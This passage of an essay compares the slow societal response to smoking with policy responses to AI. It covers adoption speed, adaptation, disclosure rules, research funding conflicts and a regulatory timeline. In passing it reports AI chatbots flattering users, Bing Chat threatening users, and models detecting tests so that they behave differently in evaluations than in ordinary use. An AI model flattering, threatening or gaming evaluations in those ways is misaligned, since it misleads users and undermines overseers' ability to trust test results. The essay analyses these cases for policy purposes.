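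Companies are also giving AI more freedom to act. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's "dots", assistants that are always on and act without waiting for a request. They can sign in to websites with the user's permission, but the user must confirm every payment. OpenAI introduced them in September 2026 and had extended them to its $20-a-month plan by December. These are consumer products that people can switch off, so they are far from the systems in the worst scenarios.

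When a failure would be permanent, even a small yearly risk adds up over a long delay. If the chance of such a failure is p each year, the chance of at least one in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the yearly chance is 1%, the total risk over 14 years, the time between the first large smoking studies and the 1964 report, is 13%. Over the roughly 60 years that American smoking then took to fall below 10%, it is 45%. But if the yearly chance is 0.01%, the total over 60 years is only 0.6%. The argument therefore depends heavily on the yearly chance, which nobody knows and which we can't learn from the history of smoking.

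Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development to gain time. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he says "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to make AI safer. This assumes that safety research would make real progress in that time.

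A year or two would have made little difference to the decline of smoking, which depended on the habits of tens of millions of addicted people. It could matter much more for autonomous systems, because the main defence is for a small number of developers to test and contain them before release. That doesn't require waiting for a generation of users to quit or die, but it has to work much earlier, and developers may have only one chance to get it right.

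Tobacco is more useful here as a warning about who holds the evidence. Cigarette companies' own scientists accepted the link with cancer decades before the public could read their documents. METR's study of Anthropic also depended on the company's private data, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up their work, which is a reasonable concern. It had also invited METR in, which the cigarette companies never did with their critics. But outsiders still have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

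## The case that society can respond to AI sooner than it did to cigarettes

Several of the reasons smoking took decades to decline don't apply to AI. Lung cancer took decades to appear, researchers had to develop new methods to link it to smoking, and then tens of millions of addicted people had to quit one at a time. Researchers can measure some effects of a chatbot on the same day, and a company can change it for every user overnight. Governments can also learn from the history of tobacco.

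### Whether slow adoption gives society time

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI changes society much more slowly than the technology itself improves. They distinguish four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new norms, laws and ways of organising work.

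Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in AI models need not cause an equally sudden change in society. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it, which leaves many chances to intervene. They expect the same even if AI starts improving its own design, because a better model can't remove obstacles outside it, such as a hospital's approval process.

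Their original essay reported that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In a 40-hour week, that is an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker. These figures are now two years old, and ChatGPT's weekly users have more than doubled since April 2025. oliviahelens's blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes the 2024 figures but objects that a change can begin slowly and still be unlike anything before it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at AI Futures Project, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly.

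The slow-adoption argument is convincing for hospitals and courts, but much less so for consumer chatbots, which people can start using without anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example shows how quickly use can change. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, hardly anyone was using them. Then GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, so users no longer had to decide to adopt them, and their use rose dramatically.

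An organisation that takes years to adopt a useful tool may take just as long to adopt a safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still relies on technology from the mid-twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Slow adoption therefore gives society more time to respond only if it delays the use of AI more than it delays the safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's social effects are hard to predict. AI companions and the harms of AI flattery surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised when they wrote. They had also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, however, AI raised donations by three times as much as professional fundraisers did. This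 counts somewhat against the prediction, since giving to charity costs people money, even if it isn't quite acting against their own interests.

Because of this uncertainty, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing to cope with many kinds of harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* contrasts this with trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands, an approach that fails completely if its single barrier fails. No single measure explains all of the decline in smoking, which supports spreading defences widely.

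However, resilience helps much less against an irreversible failure. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can keep control of AI even if it has the wrong goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". If they are wrong, slow adoption may not help, since an autonomous system could do serious damage while its developer was still testing it.

Their argument also doesn't justify delaying laws on harms AI already causes. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, makes this point about misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). The point applies equally to chatbots that flatter their users.

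### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a society might organise adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an AI capability that people already have without changing the AI itself. Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on AI systems to become less practical as AI gets cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

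A society can adapt to AI by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it so that it does less damage, or remedying the damage afterwards. One harmful use is spear phishing, in which criminals send an email tailored to trick a particular person into giving them access to a company's secrets. AI can write such emails in bulk.

To avoid attacks, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. To defend against the emails that still arrive, it can train staff to spot them and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. To limit the damage from a theft, it can keep false documents among the real ones, so the thief doesn't know which to trust.

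Some invented numbers show how these measures combine. Suppose criminals send 1,000 emails a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $100,000. The yearly loss is $2 million. Now suppose avoidance reduces the emails to 800, defence halves the success rate and remedies cut the cost of each success to $70,000:

yearly loss = 800 × 0.01 × $70,000 = $560,000

That is 72% less. But if AI then lets the criminals send four times as many emails, the loss rises to $2.24 million, which is more than it was before the company did anything. Defences against AI therefore have to keep improving. Bernardi and colleagues recommend a continuous cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. A smoke-free law needs much less updating, because a cigarette smoked indoors does much the same harm to bystanders as it did thirty years ago.

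This framework suits scams and cyberattacks better than flattery. When a chatbot flatters its users too much, the most direct remedy is to change the chatbot, which Bernardi and colleagues don't count as adaptation. This is still practical while a few companies run the most popular chatbots.

### Requiring disclosure before the harm is proven

Governments often hesitate to regulate AI because the evidence of harm is weak. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in this tactic. He wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

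The proposed solution depends on distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, while process rules govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require disclosure immediately, because disclosure produces the missing evidence.

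Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind, including registering powerful models, letting outsiders assess their risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had nine fully in place and five partly in place in February 2025. The UK and the US each had only one in place, a government institute that studies AI risks.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, draw a similar lesson from tobacco. Governor Gavin Newsom requested their report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. They argue that cigarette companies left the public and lawmakers badly informed by keeping what they knew private, and that disclosure alone wouldn't have been enough, because companies can also distort public evidence. They therefore want independent experts to check AI companies' claims, and a system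 for reporting harms after AI products are released. They caution that AI companies may have different motives from tobacco companies, since many have called for transparency and published safety plans.

This agreement is encouraging because it shows that people who disagree about how much evidence a ban needs can still support rules that produce more evidence. Casper and colleagues criticise an earlier article by Bommasani and others, which said that strict AI rules should meet a high standard of evidence. They also object that the article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors.

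But the history of tobacco only partly supports the lesson about disclosure. The most important studies of smoking and lung cancer were public by 1954, and governments still did little for years after the 1964 report. Earlier access to company documents would have made the industry's denials harder to believe, but it wouldn't have stopped congressmen from tobacco states from opposing new laws.

Disclosure probably matters more for AI than it did for cigarettes. Anyone could buy a cigarette and study the people who smoked it, but only OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT and what it has changed in the model. When Microsoft's Bing Chat sent threatening messages to some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. OpenAI did publish an explanation after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, so other developers could learn from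 the mistake.

A good disclosure rule also has to require companies to look for problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against describing dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. A rule that covered only existing documents would reward companies for not investigating.

The usual objection to rules like these is the cost of complying, but Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do much of the work they require. A government can spare smaller companies by applying the rules only to models that took more than a set amount of computing power or money to build. This threshold is a crude measure of danger, but if it catches a harmless model, the main burden on the developer is some extra paperwork.

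### Who pays for the research

Disclosure is less useful if the experts who interpret it depend on the companies. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Of the 149 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received awards or grants from large technology companies.

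Among professors who had published on AI ethics, the share was 19 of 33, or 58%. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and funding received as students, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie. Another 16 had published too little about their finances to be classified, so the true share with some tie was between 65% and 98%.

A financial tie doesn't prove bias, and this broadest measure counts even an old internship. One of the two authors had interned at Google. The tobacco industry's research fund went much further by refusing proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous and supporting work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

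Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that their comparison has limits. They don't claim that technology companies set out to distort research, because no lawsuit has exposed those companies' internal plans as lawsuits did for tobacco. They also note that the four elite universities they studied may not be typical, that most people think large technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it is much harder to show that an algorithm has damaged a society than that smoking killed someone. They chose tobacco partly because it provokes a strong reaction against conflicts of interest, so the analogy is more useful as a warning than as evidence.

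Cutting all ties with the companies would also make research harder, because researchers often need a company's help to study its systems. OpenAI took part in the 28-day study of emotional reliance on ChatGPT, so companies don't always suppress unwelcome results. Independent funding, combined with a legal right to the data, would let researchers keep that access without depending on the companies.

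### The response since 2022

Since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, governments and companies have responded far faster than they did to cigarettes.

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Microsoft limits the length of Bing Chat conversations within days of reports of its threats |
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| October 2023 | President Biden issues an order on AI safety, which President Trump revokes in January 2025 |
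| March 2024 | The European Parliament passes the EU's AI Act |
| December 2024 | South Korea passes a general law on AI |
| April 2025 | OpenAI begins withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update after three days |
| September 2025 | California passes a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| November 2025 | New York's law on companion chatbots takes effect, followed by California's in January 2026 |
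| 2026 | China's rules on humanlike AI services take effect |
| August 2026 | The EU's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models begin |

New York's AI law took effect three years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas Congress took 15 years from the first large lung cancer studies to require a mild warning on cigarette packs. But Europe's speed was partly good timing, since the European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

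Some company responses have taken longer than a few days. Character.AI, a companion app, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, about a year after a mother sued it over her son's suicide.

The New York and California laws on companion chatbots require companies to respond when users express suicidal thoughts, which addresses the most serious harm directly. They also require companies to remind users that the chatbot isn't human, but Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that these reminders will do little about flattery.

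AI companies have also paused some of their work voluntarily and signed accords with governments. A pause can begin immediately, and because it costs the company money, it is more convincing than the cigarette companies' 1954 promise to protect public health. But the company decides when to end it, and its competitors don't have to join. British cigarette companies used voluntary agreements to avoid binding laws, and AI accords could have the same effect unless governments follow them with enforceable rules.

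Fast responses can also be short-lived. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and a proposed Canadian AI law failed in Parliament. Weak national laws can block stronger local ones. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this happened with tobacco. South Dakota considered requiring a skull and crossbones on cigarette packs, but weaker federal rules overrode the states' efforts. Congress could also override state AI laws with weaker federal ones.

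### Whether any harm has fallen

A law doesn't necessarily reduce harm, as the early state bans on cigarettes showed. To show that we are adapting to AI, we need evidence that a harm has fallen, and preferably that it fell because of society's response.

The GPT-4o reversal passes this test only in a narrow sense. OpenAI withdrew one unusually flattering version, which probably protected many people. But Cheng and colleagues' study, released about six months later, found flattery across the leading models, so the wider problem remained.

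It is too early to judge the laws on companion chatbots. Researchers could compare teenagers in New York and California with teenagers in other states, before and after the laws took effect. But companies may find it easier to make the same changes everywhere. That would protect more people, but without a comparison group, nobody could tell how much the laws had achieved.

### Which tobacco measures would work for AI

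Most of the levers that reduced smoking have some counterpart for AI, though few would work in the same way.

| Tobacco lever | Possible counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | A tax on use or computing power | It would also discourage useful AI |
| Publicity | Published test results and reports of harm | There is no single danger to warn about |
| Advertising bans | No marketing of companion apps to children | The chatbot itself can encourage more use |
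| Pack warnings | Labels and reminders | Most users already know they are talking to an AI |
| Smoke-free laws | Bans on uses that harm other people | Offenders can be hard to trace |
| Age limits | Age checks for companion apps | Children can evade them, and adults lose some privacy |
| Limits on nicotine | Limits on flattery and manipulation | A model may behave differently in a test |
| Safer substitutes | Less flattering chatbots | Companies may earn more from heavier use |
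| Lawsuits | Claims against AI developers | It is hard to prove what caused the harm |

The most serious gap is taxes, which would suit AI less well than they suit cigarettes. Higher prices did more than any other measure in the simulations of Brazil and the United States. A cigarette tax works well because every cigarette does some harm and is worth discouraging. A chatbot conversation might deepen someone's dependence or teach them algebra, and a tax on use would discourage both. Many people also use free versions, so a tax has no price to raise unless the company starts charging.

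Rules about the product itself are more promising for AI than they were for tobacco. If New Zealand had kept its plan to remove nearly all the nicotine from cigarettes, smokers would have had to go through withdrawal or get nicotine elsewhere. A company can make a chatbot less flattering with one update, and most users would probably notice only a slight change in tone.

It is hard to test whether the company has really done it. "Light" cigarettes seemed safer only on a smoking machine, and AI could repeat that problem. Bommasani and colleagues report that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a chatbot could seem balanced in an official test and still flatter its users in ordinary use, even if nobody had designed it to cheat. Regulators would do better to check samples of real conversations, with users' identities removed, which is another reason to require disclosure.

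Substitutes are promising too, because a better chatbot can be as easy to use as the one it replaces. In Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison, nearly half of people preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them. Many users might therefore choose one without any law, if companies offered a real choice and made switching easy.

Bans on AI uses that harm other people have the same political advantage as smoke-free laws, because they protect people who did not choose the risk. Few people would defend the freedom to make a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent. This argument doesn't apply to an adult who spends every evening talking to a companion app. Governments were slow to restrict smoking when they thought smokers were harming only themselves, and they may be equally slow to restrict companion apps.

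### No common measure of harm, and competition between countries

Tobacco researchers could count lung cancer deaths and survey smoking in much the same way for decades. AI has no equivalent measures, because its possible harms range from loneliness to cyberattacks. Bernardi and colleagues also think AI causes harm far more indirectly and unpredictably than smoking does. Without an agreed measure, a government can't easily tell whether its policies are working, and a company can point to whichever figure is improving.

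Measuring how well prepared a society is has the same problem. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) proposed indicators of how vulnerable a country is to AI-assisted attacks, how well it could cope with one and how well it is preparing for the longer term. They applied them to Australia and found some weaknesses, such as its stockpiles for health emergencies. But they couldn't say whether the country was prepared enough, because nobody has defined how much preparation is enough.

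A modest start would be to ask a large sample of people the same questions about chatbots every year, such as whether they have tried and failed to use them less. Like the smoking rate, the answers wouldn't capture every harm, but they would show whether one kind of dependence was rising or falling. The survey would be most useful if it began before most people had formed their habits.

Competition between countries is harder to overcome. A country that reduces smoking gets healthier citizens even if its neighbours do nothing, so the tobacco treaty could be useful without penalties. A country that slows its most advanced AI may fear that a rival will overtake it economically or militarily. Even Bommasani and colleagues, who want stronger safeguards, treat American competitiveness as something California's AI policy should support.

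Competition between countries mostly affects rules on developing powerful models. A country gives up very little strategic advantage by keeping children off companion apps or making chatbots less flattering, so it can act alone, as countries did with smoking. Autonomous systems are harder to address alone, because one country's restraint doesn't protect it from a dangerous system that another country builds.
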